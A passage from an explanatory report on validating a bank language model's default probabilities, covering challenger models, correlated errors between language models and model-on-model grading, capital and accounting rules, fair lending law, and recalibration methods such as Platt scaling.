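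Comparing two models' PDs removes the effect of the economy completely only if both models respond to it in the same way. A language model that reads last quarter's accounts may raise its PDs in a recession, while the PDs from a scorecard built on ten-year averages barely change. The gap between them would then change with the economy, even if neither model had become less accurate over the long run.

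### Benchmarking in the guidance

The 2011 US guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also published, made benchmarking part of ongoing monitoring. Its examples of credit risk benchmarks were models from vendors or industry consortia and data from retail credit bureaus. The guidance treated a close match as evidence for a model, but warned banks not to take "a false degree of comfort" from it.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 text mentions benchmarking once, in its passage on conceptual soundness. According to that passage, examining a model's theory may be important for some models, but interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical" for others. Benchmarking suits a language model, because a validator who cannot check the model's theory can still run a second model on the same files in a day.

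Comparing models' outputs is a poor substitute for examining their design, however, because two badly designed models can produce the same number. The 2026 text also drops the warning about false comfort. Its closest equivalent is a passage on aggregate risk, which lists "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" among the things that can affect several models at once. This clearly applies to two language models trained on much of the same text.

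### The error that two models share

Suppose the model in use has a bias of s + u₁ in log-odds and the challenger has a bias of s + u₂. Here s is the part they share, and u₁ and u₂ are the parts specific to each. The gap between them is:

(s + u₁) − (s + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

The shared part cancels in the same way as the outcome. However large s is, it has no effect on the gap.

The lender runs two challenger models on its 2,000 files. A language model from another developer gives an average PD of 3.1%, and a conventional scorecard gives 4.1%. In log-odds, the lender's model is 0.034 below the other language model and 0.324 below the scorecard. The table shows the bias each model would have if the true PD were 3%, 4% or 6%.

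| If the true PD were | Model in use (3.0%) | Second language model (3.1%) | Scorecard (4.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | +0.034 | +0.324 |
| 4% | −0.298 | −0.264 | +0.026 |
| 6% | −0.725 | −0.691 | −0.401 |

The gaps are the same in every row, so the lender cannot use them to work out which row it is in. If the lender had run only the second language model, it would have found near-perfect agreement and might have approved a model that misses a quarter of the defaults. Comparison with the scorecard reveals a disagreement that needs explaining, but doesn't show which approach has the wrong level.

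Adding more models does not solve this, and a majority vote can make it worse. If the lender compares each model with the average of the other two, the scorecard appears 0.307 too high, the model in use 0.179 too low and the second language model 0.128 too low. The scorecard looks like the outlier, although it is the most accurate of the three.

Visa researchers Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with real models in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. They had five language models write explanations of the payment risks of different kinds of merchant, then score their own and each other's work out of 10. They measured each model's bias as its score minus the average of the other four, and proved that these deviations always add up to zero. If all five models scored every text half a point too high, this measure would not detect the bias.

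GPT-5.1 scored its own text 0.33 points below the other models' average, so it looked too harsh. The researchers then asked 26 payments professionals to score the same texts without knowing which model had written them. The language models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the professionals', and GPT-5.1's score for its own text was within 0.01 of the professionals'. The professionals could be too strict, and the scores measured the quality of writing and reasoning rather than the chance of a loss. But comparing the models only with one another could not have shown that they were collectively more generous than the professionals.

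### How often language models err together

The second language model would still be a useful check if s were small. Researchers have tested whether s is small mostly by counting shared mistakes on questions with known answers, and they have found many.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study. It compared pairs drawn from 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 71 models on another 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

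Their third test is closer to credit assessment. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own for 450 pairings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating adds the same apparent error to both models' results.

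Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. With k models and an average error correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

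Hard questions that any two competent judges would miss explain little of the overlap in errors in these studies. When Kohli grouped the questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adjusted for difficulty differently, and the average correlation between leading models barely changed on their main benchmark.

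Hossain and colleagues also tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses with 91–93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. When a leading model was paired with a small open one, the correlation was only 0.07. The small models were right about 66% of the time, so the lender would gain independence but lose considerable accuracy.

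Changing developer may help less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both do so with probability:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Among 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. With p at 10%, the formula gives a drop in joint acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the 1% that independence would give. In the actual tests, joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, and it rose slightly with another.

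None of these correlations measures the lender's kind of error. A correlation measures whether two models' errors rise and fall together from case to case, after subtracting each model's average error. If both models understated every firm's log-odds by 0.298, that constant would not affect the correlation. A high correlation is a reason to doubt that two models are independent, but the size of s depends on their average signed errors.

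*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the error correlation and average errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation averaged 0.77, partly because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. The average errors are more informative. GPT-4o overstated the chance of "yes" by 11.8 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0. Comparing GPT-4o with Claude would have shown the 4.7-point gap between them but not the 7.1 points of overstatement they shared.

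Fezzi's cancer trials show the same pattern in newer models. All four erred in the same direction, so comparing any two would have hidden part of the error. Zhang's stock calls are weaker evidence than their error correlation of 0.96 suggests. All three models answered "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets, and models that give the same answer are right or wrong together, so the high correlation follows almost directly.

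Nobody appears to have measured average signed errors for several language models on the same real loans, so the size of s in small-business lending is unknown. The lender has no good reason to assume it is zero.

### One language model grading another

To save time, a validator might ask a second language model to read each file, the stated PD and the explanation, and mark the PD as reasonable or not. This still compares two language models, so the bias they share is as hard to detect as when their PDs are compared directly. A grader that would have estimated 3.1% will probably mark 3% as reasonable and may mark the scorecard's 4.1% as too high.

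Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used leading models to grade others without an answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict, then had nine models grade 39 others on 8,707 questions. Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version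 of the test and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and score weakened when the researchers controlled for accuracy, but it remained significant for every grader. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

Hiding the name of the model under review helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues hid it, the models' bias towards or against their own work shrank by about a quarter on average and never changed direction.

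Checks for contradictions don't need outcome data, but they miss consistent mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If two models each label both claims true, they must share an error. But if each labels only the false claim true, the check can't distinguish this from correct agreement. Cho and Koshiyama's skew measure has the same limitation for PDs, since a model that consistently gives 3% for default and 97% for repayment would pass even if 3% were wrong.

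Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring graders' shared mistakes on a small set of trusted answers. For a PD, those answers would have to come from actual defaults or from credit officers, who may make errors of their own. According to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), the estimate is "silently wrong" if the people who build the reference set share the graders' biases. Officers who have spent a year reading the language model's PDs would be a poor choice because they may have come to share its biases.

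A second language model can still check the first model's work against the file. It can look for figures in the explanation that don't appear in the accounts, or for a tax debt that the first model overlooked. These checks are useful for assessing conceptual soundness, but they don't test whether the PD is too high or too low.

### Which challenger to use

The best challenger for finding a signed bias is a model whose average PD doesn't come from text, such as a logistic scorecard. When a bank fits a scorecard with a constant term and no constraints, the scorecard's average PD exactly equals the default rate in the data, so that average comes from the bank's own defaults.

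The scorecard's average PD is itself uncertain, because it depends partly on whether the years in the data happened to be good or bad. If the scorecard uses ten independent years with 2,000 loans each, a true PD of 4% and the asset correlation of 0.12 from the earlier back-testing example, its average has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a scorecard PD of 4.1% is compatible with a true PD of 3%. With a correlation of 0.02, the standard error falls to about 0.4 percentage points, and the scorecard is much stronger evidence against the language model.

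Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also learn from defaults. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that they and similar methods consistently outperformed logistic regression. A model can rank borrowers well and still give PDs that are too high or too low overall, so the bank should recalibrate the trees on separate data. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), recalibrated trees had average PDs of 8.7–9.2% in simulations where 8.6–9.1% of borrowers defaulted. On real home-equity loans, the remaining error in log-odds ranged from −0.19 to +0.08, depending on how the researchers split the data. If defaults were unusually rare or common over ten years, trees and a scorecard fitted to those years would share the resulting error, so their agreement wouldn't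 confirm the level of the PDs either.

A euro area bank that uses the language model's PDs to calculate capital may need a simpler model anyway. The ECB expects a model's performance to justify its complexity, and the bank can hardly show this without comparing the language model with a simpler one.

The lender can also accidentally make its scorecard a poor challenger by including the scorecard's PD in the language model's prompt. Datta and Prahallad improved a language model's ranking of credit card borrowers by giving it another model's PD in this way. If the lender did the same, its two PDs would probably move closer together, but only because one was an input to the other.

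Agency ratings and bond prices bring in outside information, but few small businesses have either. Bond prices also tend to imply PDs above actual default rates, because investors want extra compensation for risk. Credit bureau scores or pooled data from other lenders are more practical for these borrowers, provided they use the same definition of default.

Credit officers can read everything the language model reads. On Kohli's tasks, the same calculation gave human annotators 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But officers are expensive, and they may share the language model's biases, because it learned from text that people wrote. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, forecasters' biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases, although five data points are weak evidence.

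| Challenger | Independence from a language model | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scorecard | High; its level comes from defaults | Low if the bank has the data | Reflects the luck of past years; ignores text |
| Gradient-boosted trees | High, but low relative to a scorecard on the same data | Moderate | Needs recalibration; harder to explain |
| Language model from another developer | Low or unknown | Very low | May share the bias |
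| Agency ratings or market-implied PDs | Fairly high | Low to moderate | Rarely exist for small firms; market PDs include a risk premium |
| Panel of credit officers | Moderate | High | Slow; officers may be influenced by the model |

The scorecard is the lender's best main challenger. A panel of officers could review about 100 files where the scorecard and the language model differ most. The second language model is worth running because it costs little, but the lender should use it to find misread documents and badly worded prompts, and should give no weight to its agreement on the average PD.

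### Running the comparison

Both models should assess the same firms, on the same date, for default within the same period. If the scorecard counts a payment 60 days late as a default and the prompt asks about 90 days, part of the gap between their estimates comes from the different definitions. *Capital Models Benchmarking*, from the derivatives trade association ISDA, applies the same principle to comparisons between banks, which run their models on identical hypothetical portfolios. Small lenders could compare their models on invented loan files to avoid sharing customers' data.

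The bank should keep the sign of every difference and report the results by industry, region, firm size and PD level, since opposite errors in two segments can cancel in the total.

The bank must set the threshold for an investigation before anyone sees the results, or it can choose one that the model passes. The threshold should reflect the harm a bias would do and the challenger's uncertainty. Suppose the lender sets it at 0.20 in log-odds. The gap of 0.324 with the scorecard exceeds this, while the gap of 0.034 between the language models does not. But with the ten-year scorecard, a perfectly calibrated language model would also exceed the threshold nearly half the time if the asset correlation were 0.12, and about 6% of the time if it were 0.02. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection.

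Investigators can first rule out differences in definitions, missing documents and the years chosen for the scorecard as reasons for the models' disagreement. After that, they need data on actual defaults to judge which model forecasts better. A suitable method is parallel outcomes analysis, which the 2011 guidance described for comparing an adjusted model with the original. The bank tests both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes.

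One year of defaults can be enough to show which model is right if the models disagree about only some of the borrowers. Suppose they agree that shops have a PD of 4%, but the language model gives restaurants 2.8% and the scorecard gives them 5%. In a bad year, 6% of shops default. Under the credit model used earlier, a shock of that size would raise the restaurants' default rate to about 4.2% if the language model were right and about 7.5% if the scorecard were right. Among 1,000 restaurants, that would mean about 42 defaults or 75. The shops act as a control for the economy, as long as the shock affected both industries alike. The lender's own bias affects every borrower equally, which leaves no unaffected group to use as a control, so choosing between 3% and 4.1% still requires many years of defaults.

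## Does it matter which way the bias points?

Suppose the lender knows that its language model gives a PD of 3% to firms whose true PD is 4%. What it must do next depends on how it uses the PD. Bank capital rules permit a PD that is too high much more readily than one that is too low, while accounting standards allow neither. In lending, both errors cost money, and an error that differs between groups of applicants may also break the law.

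Most of these uses involve the same calculation:

expected loss = PD × loss given default × exposure

Loss given default (LGD) is the share of a loan that the bank fails to recover after a default. If the 2,000 firms owe 50,000 each, the lender's exposure is 100 million. With an LGD of 45%, the model's PDs imply an expected loss of 1.35 million over the year instead of the correct 1.8 million.

### Regulatory capital

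In the EU, a bank that calculates capital from its own PDs must first correct a known bias as far as possible. It must then add a "margin of conservatism that is related to the expected range of estimation errors", which must be larger where data and methods are less satisfactory. The governing law is Article 179 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which is restated in a discussion paper by the European Banking Authority, or EBA (2026).

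The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* call the first step an appropriate adjustment. It can raise or lower the PD, and the bank has to show that the result is its best estimate. For the lender, the adjustment adds 0.298 to each firm's log-odds, which raises a PD of 3% to 4%.

The margin is added to the best estimate and is the sum of three parts. Category A covers weaknesses in data and methods, including doubt about the size of the adjustment. Category B covers changes in lending standards, risk appetite or the market. Category C covers general estimation error, the uncertainty from limited data, and is the only part that must be greater than zero. A bank using a language model could need both A and B. The model's bias is a weakness of method, and if the bank starts approving firms based on the model's PDs, its lending standards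 have also changed, so past default rates may not describe the new borrowers.

Suppose the lender sets A at 0.3 percentage points, B at 0.1 and C at 0.4. Its PD for capital purposes is then 4.8%. This C is about one standard error of a default rate measured on 2,000 independent borrowers in one year. The guidelines prescribe no formula for C, only that it should reflect the spread of the estimate. A value of 0.4 would be hard to defend because, with the asset correlation of 0.12 used earlier, the standard error is about one percentage point even with ten years of data.

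If the model had stated 5.3% instead of 3%, the adjustment would have lowered the PD to 4%, and the same margins would then have raised it to 4.8%. The rules therefore treat the known part of an error the same way in both directions. They are conservative only about the unknown part, because no margin may lower the estimate.

The lender's bias has little effect on the capital requirement. Under the Basel formula for small-business loans that a bank manages as retail lending, the requirement is about 5.0 million at a PD of 3% and 5.2 million at 4%. The bias does more harm through expected loss, because an EU bank must deduct from its capital any expected loss its provisions do not cover.

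Supervisors have good reasons to prefer a PD that is too high to one that is too low. A bank with too little capital can fail, and depositors, other banks and taxpayers may share the cost. Banks also choose their own models and gain from low PDs, which let them lend more on the same capital. A supervisor who cannot observe the true PD has to allow for this incentive.

Too much caution can also do harm. The EBA warns that excess capital can hinder the financing of the real economy, and that this harm can outweigh the benefit of added stability. In its guidelines, it also tells banks to make sure that excessive adjustments do not distort their PDs and capital requirements. In its 2026 paper, the EBA considers standardizing category C because banks calculate it so differently that their results are hard to compare, and because some methods give overly conservative results where defaults are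 rare.

### The back-test for trading losses

Supervisors check models of trading losses for error in one direction only. These models estimate value-at-risk (VaR), here the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Under *Internal models approach*, part of the Basel Committee's rules, a bank compares each day's VaR with that day's trading result over 250 days. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the VaR or if either figure is missing. A loss far below the VaR never counts as an exception.

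An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The number of exceptions puts the model in one of three zones, and the zone determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. Older versions of the standard called the middle zone yellow. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which treats the days as independent.

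| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 1% of days, as they should | Chance if they exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold would both reject few accurate models and catch most inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, the bank can present further information about its model before the supervisor acts. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may withdraw permission to use the model.

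The higher multipliers roughly offset the bias. Five exceptions suggest that losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its VaR by about 14% to bring that down to 1%. The multiplier rises by about 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70.

However, no result can take the multiplier below 1.50. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions in a year, and about a 0.05% chance of producing none for three years in a row. A validator who saw three such years would have strong evidence that the VaR was too high, but the model would stay in the green zone. The test also often misses small understatements. If the model had the lender's bias of −0.298, losses would exceed the VaR on 1.34% of days, and the model would still finish in the green zone about three years out of four.

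### Loan-loss accounting

Banks set aside provisions for loans they expect to go bad. Most countries outside the United States use the international accounting standard IFRS 9, which requires the provision to reflect "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount". Its accompanying guidance rules out both worst-case and best-case estimates.

A bank cannot justify overstating a loss by calling it prudent. The conceptual framework behind these standards defines prudence as caution in making judgements under uncertainty, and it prohibits overstating either expenses or income. This is because a provision that is too large hides profit in the year the bank makes it. The bank can then release the excess in a later, weaker year and look steadier than it is.

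A bank that uses the same PD for capital and accounts therefore breaks one set of rules or the other. If the lender used its capital PD of 4.8%, its provision for the next twelve months would be 2.16 million, which is 0.36 million too high. It should remove the margin of conservatism from the PD it uses for its accounts. It usually also has to adjust that PD for current conditions and forecasts, as IFRS 9 requires, because capital PDs are long-run averages.

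The words "probability-weighted" affect how a developer writes the prompt. Suppose the lender gives a 50% chance to an ordinary year in which 3% of firms default, a 30% chance to a bad year with 7.5% and a 20% chance to a good year with 1.25%. The weighted average is 4%. If a language model's estimate reflected only the ordinary year, it would be 3%, which is sensible for the most likely year but biased as an estimate of the expected loss. A developer could test for this by prompting the model for a PD under each scenario and weighting the answers.

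The US standard for expected credit losses, known as CECL, requires an allowance that leaves loans on the balance sheet at the net amount the bank expects to collect. It doesn't use the word "unbiased" or require several scenarios, and it gives management more freedom in how to estimate that amount. A PD known to be too high or too low still produces the wrong allowance.

The same bias usually has a larger effect under CECL than under IFRS 9. The CECL allowance covers expected losses over the whole life of a loan from the first day, while IFRS 9 requires only twelve months of expected losses until the loan's credit risk has risen significantly. For three-year loans with no repayments before maturity, and ignoring interest, raising the yearly PD from 3% to 4% increases the lifetime expected loss on the lender's portfolio from 3.9 million to 5.2 million. The increase is about 1.26 million,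 compared with 0.45 million over twelve months.

### Lending and pricing

When the model understates PDs, it loosens the lender's approval policy. Suppose the lender approves firms with a stated PD of up to 3.5%. The stated odds at the cut-off are 0.035/0.965, or 0.0363. Multiplying by 1.347 to undo the bias gives odds of 0.0489, so the lender is approving firms with a true PD of up to about 4.7% while believing its limit is 3.5%. It approves every firm in the running example, but would have refused them all with an accurate model.

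The same error can cause a loss when the lender uses the estimates to set prices. If it charges each firm enough to cover the expected loss and the lender's other costs, plus a profit of 0.3% of the loan, it expects to earn 300,000 a year on 100 million of loans. Actual losses average 450,000 more than it allowed for, so it loses 150,000 instead.

The pricing error is largest for the riskiest firms. A constant shift of −0.298 lowers a true PD of 1% to 0.74%, which underprices the loan by about 0.12% of its value at an LGD of 45%. The same shift lowers a true PD of 20% to 15.7%, which underprices the loan by about 1.9%. If competitors price correctly, risky firms have the most to gain from choosing this lender, and its portfolio will become riskier over time.

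A bias of +0.298 has the opposite effect. The model gives a firm with a true PD of 4% a PD of 5.3%. If the firm accepts the loan offer, it pays for an expected loss of 2.4% of the loan rather than 1.8%. At a cut-off of 3.5%, the lender refuses every firm with a true PD above about 2.6%.

For the bank, wrongly refusing firms near the cut-off costs about as much as wrongly accepting them. Suppose the interest rate exactly covers a PD of 3.5% and true PDs are spread evenly on both sides of that figure. With the negative bias, the extra loans lose about 2,600 a year for each million lent. With the positive bias, the bank gives up about 2,000 a year for each million it refuses to lend. A supervisor concerned with the bank's survival would worry more about wrongly accepting firms, but a shareholder has little reason to prefer either error.

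The two errors differ more in how easily the bank can find them. Loans that should not have been made eventually default and enter the bank's records. When the bank wrongly refuses a firm, it has no record of how the loan would have performed, so neither back-tests nor a shadow run can reveal the error. The bank could find such errors only by approving some firms it would normally refuse, as an experiment, or by buying data on how refused firms performed with other lenders.

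### When the bias differs between groups

As in the earlier example of two regions, a model with no signed bias overall may give one group a PD of 3% and another 5% when both have a true PD of 4%. At a cut-off of 3.5%, the lender approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second. If the groups differ in race, sex or another legally protected characteristic, the lender may face a discrimination claim.

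In the United States, the main federal law against credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers both business and consumer credit. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognized disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the old and new wording.

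A biased PD would have been difficult to defend on those grounds. If one group defaults more often, a lender can argue that it needs to account for the risk, but overstating that risk is hard to justify because an accurate PD would serve the lender's business better and harm fewer applicants.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed this test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". A neutral criterion still breaks the law if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. An unintended difference in a language model's bias would therefore not violate the regulation. A bank that knows of the difference and keeps using the model faces more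 legal risk. Knowledge is not the same as intent, but a validation report that the bank ignored could become evidence in a claim.

The new rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set it aside. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, describes a second suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers. The Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that suit. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could find that the Act itself covers disparate impact, whatever the regulation states.

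Other laws still cover unintended effects. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. According to NCLC, the Act applies to loans secured by a home, which could include a business loan secured by the owner's house. The housing department proposed in January to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The proposal would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

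Several states have their own rules. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has adopted a new disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

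That argument is strong against the most obvious remedy for a biased PD. In the two-group example, a statistician would add about 0.30 to the log-odds of the first group and subtract about 0.23 from those of the second. If the groups are racial, the bank would be calculating PDs by race, which is intentional different treatment. The argument is weaker against other remedies. The bank can look for the information in the file that causes the gap, such as the name of a neighbourhood, and remove it for every applicant. Or it can use a different model.

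Correcting a bias does not always help the disadvantaged group either. The conventional lending model described earlier understated the default risk of Black borrowers, so a more accurate version would have raised their PDs. Understating a group's risk gives it more access to credit but also leads to more loans that borrowers cannot repay.

The CFPB left the rules on adverse action notices unchanged. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant and either give specific reasons or, in some cases, explain how to ask for them. Bias matters here mostly when it points upwards, because an applicant whose PD is too low gets the loan and so receives no notice. An applicant refused because of an overstated PD might read that cash flow was weak. This could accurately describe what the model relied on, but the applicant would not learn from it that the same cash flow should have produced a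 lower PD.

Outsiders will also have less data to find such errors in small-business lending. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed what lenders must report on these loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the change removed data on prices and reasons for denial.

British and EU law still cover unintended effects. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives apply a similar test to race and sex discrimination in access to services. An overstated PD would be as hard to justify under these tests as under the old American one.

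Europeans rely partly on data protection law where Americans have adverse action notices. EU law gives individuals a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A language model's PD could also qualify. British law also lets people contest significant automated decisions and ask for human review. Like the AI Act, these laws protect sole traders but not limited companies.

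### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

A bank may also use a language model to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent or involves laundered money. If staff investigate the 500 most suspicious payments each day, a constant bias has no effect because the order stays the same. If the bank instead investigates every payment with a stated probability above 1%, a bias of −0.298 means that it investigates only payments with a true probability above 1.34%.

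Understated probabilities lead to missed cases, which are usually the more serious error because banks have a legal duty to report suspicious activity. But overstated probabilities lead banks to block honest customers' payments, and the false alarms can make real cases harder to find. US agencies had a separate statement on models for money-laundering controls, but the Federal Reserve withdrew it in April 2026 when it replaced its general guidance.

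### Is a conservative bias safe?

Bankers call an error conservative if it makes risk look larger. OSFI lists making a model more conservative among the ways to reduce the risk that remains after other controls. The 2011 US guidance was more cautious. It said that using models conservatively was generally prudent, but that banks should define and measure any conservatism they claimed. It also warned that conservatism could discourage banks from improving their models and lead users to discount the results. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent passage.

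The lender's 4.8% is conservative only for capital. In the accounts it overstates losses, and in lending it leads the bank to reject sound firms. The Federal Reserve notes that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommends further analysis before a bank does so. EU capital rules make it harder to keep a separate PD for capital, because the PDs a bank uses for capital must also play an essential part in its credit approvals and risk management. The bank may still use different figures if it can justify them. The simplest arrangement is to store the best estimate of 4% as the common figure and add a margin only for uses that need one.

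Overstating a PD can also make a later rise in risk look smaller. Under IFRS 9, a bank has to provide for lifetime losses once a loan's risk has risen significantly since the bank granted it. Suppose a lender treats a doubling of the PD as significant. A firm had a true PD of 4% when it borrowed, but the model in use at the time put it at 5.3%. The lender later installs an accurate model, and the firm's PD rises to 9%. That is 2.25 times the true starting PD but only 1.7 times the recorded one, so the lender keeps providing for twelve months of losses when it should provide for lifetime losses. If the old model had stayed in use, its bias would have inflated both figures and the loan would still have crossed the threshold. The problem arises when the bank changes models, which users of rented language models may have to do often.

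Extra caution can also be too crude to cover the error. Suppose the lender does not correct the bias but adds 1.8 percentage points to each of the model's PDs. A firm with a true PD of 4% gets 4.8%, which looks safe. A firm with a true PD of 1% gets 2.5%, which is far too high. A firm with a true PD of 20% gets 17.5%, so the lender still understates the risk of the borrowers most likely to default.

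The EBA therefore does not accept an adjustment or a margin as a substitute for repairing the model. A bank should have a plan to fix the underlying weakness within a reasonable time, and it can reduce the margins in categories A and B as it does so. A bank that rents a language model cannot repair the model itself, but it can change the prompt, the documents or the supplier.

A fixed margin can hide a worsening bias. If a vendor's update doubled the lender's bias to −0.596, a firm with a true PD of 4% would get a stated PD of 2.2%. Adding the 1.8-point margin would bring it to 4.0%, so the final PD would pass a test even though the bank had no margin left.

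## How can a known bias be corrected, and when should use be limited?

A bank that knows its model's PDs are too low can correct them, restrict how staff use them, or do both. Applying a correction is simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to establish how large the correction should be and whether every borrower needs the same one.

### From a single shift to flexible methods

The simplest recalibration adds a constant c to every borrower's log-odds:

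corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + c

The bank chooses c so that the corrected PDs add up to the number of defaults it observed. The lender's 2,000 firms produced 80 defaults, so it sets c to about 0.30. Adding this to each firm's log-odds of default raises each PD from 3% to 4%, which brings the total to 80.

Since the bank estimates only one number, c, it needs relatively few defaults. With 80 independent defaults, c has a standard error of about 0.11. But defaults cluster in bad years, so a correction fitted to one year also reflects that year's economic conditions. If a PD of 3% were correct but a bad year produced 80 defaults, adding 0.30 would make an accurate model overstate risk by one percentage point. Even if the bank sets the level from ten years of defaults, the standard error is about 0.26, nearly as large as the 0.30 correction.

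Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, changes the slope as well:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Platt scaling uses the calibration regression from back-testing to produce new PDs. Its slope matters if the model is overconfident. For the model that multiplies log-odds by 1.094, adding 0.298 to the log-odds corrects the estimate for a firm with a true PD of 4%, but a firm with a true PD of 1% gets 0.88% and a firm with a true PD of 20% gets 22.8%. Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 0.914 would correct both estimates. However, the lender would need roughly 600 defaults to distinguish that slope from 1, even if its borrowers' log-odds had a standard deviation of 1. With only 80 defaults, it is usually safer to keep the slope at 1.

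Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated PD never means a lower risk. The bank sorts its borrowers by stated PD and compares the default rates of neighbouring groups. It merges two neighbouring groups whenever the one with lower PDs defaulted more often. Each final group's default rate becomes its corrected PD. The method can fit a curve of almost any shape, but it also fits random variation in defaults. If the 50 safest firms each have a true PD of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of them defaults in a given year, and isotonic regression would then give them all a PD of zero.

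| Method | What the bank estimates | Error it can remove | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | One number | The same log-odds error for everyone | Dozens of defaults, from several years |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A shift combined with over- or underconfidence | Hundreds of defaults, across a range of PDs |
| Isotonic regression | One rate for each group | Any error that leaves the order intact | About 25 defaults per group for a standard error of a fifth of the rate |

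### When borrowers need different corrections

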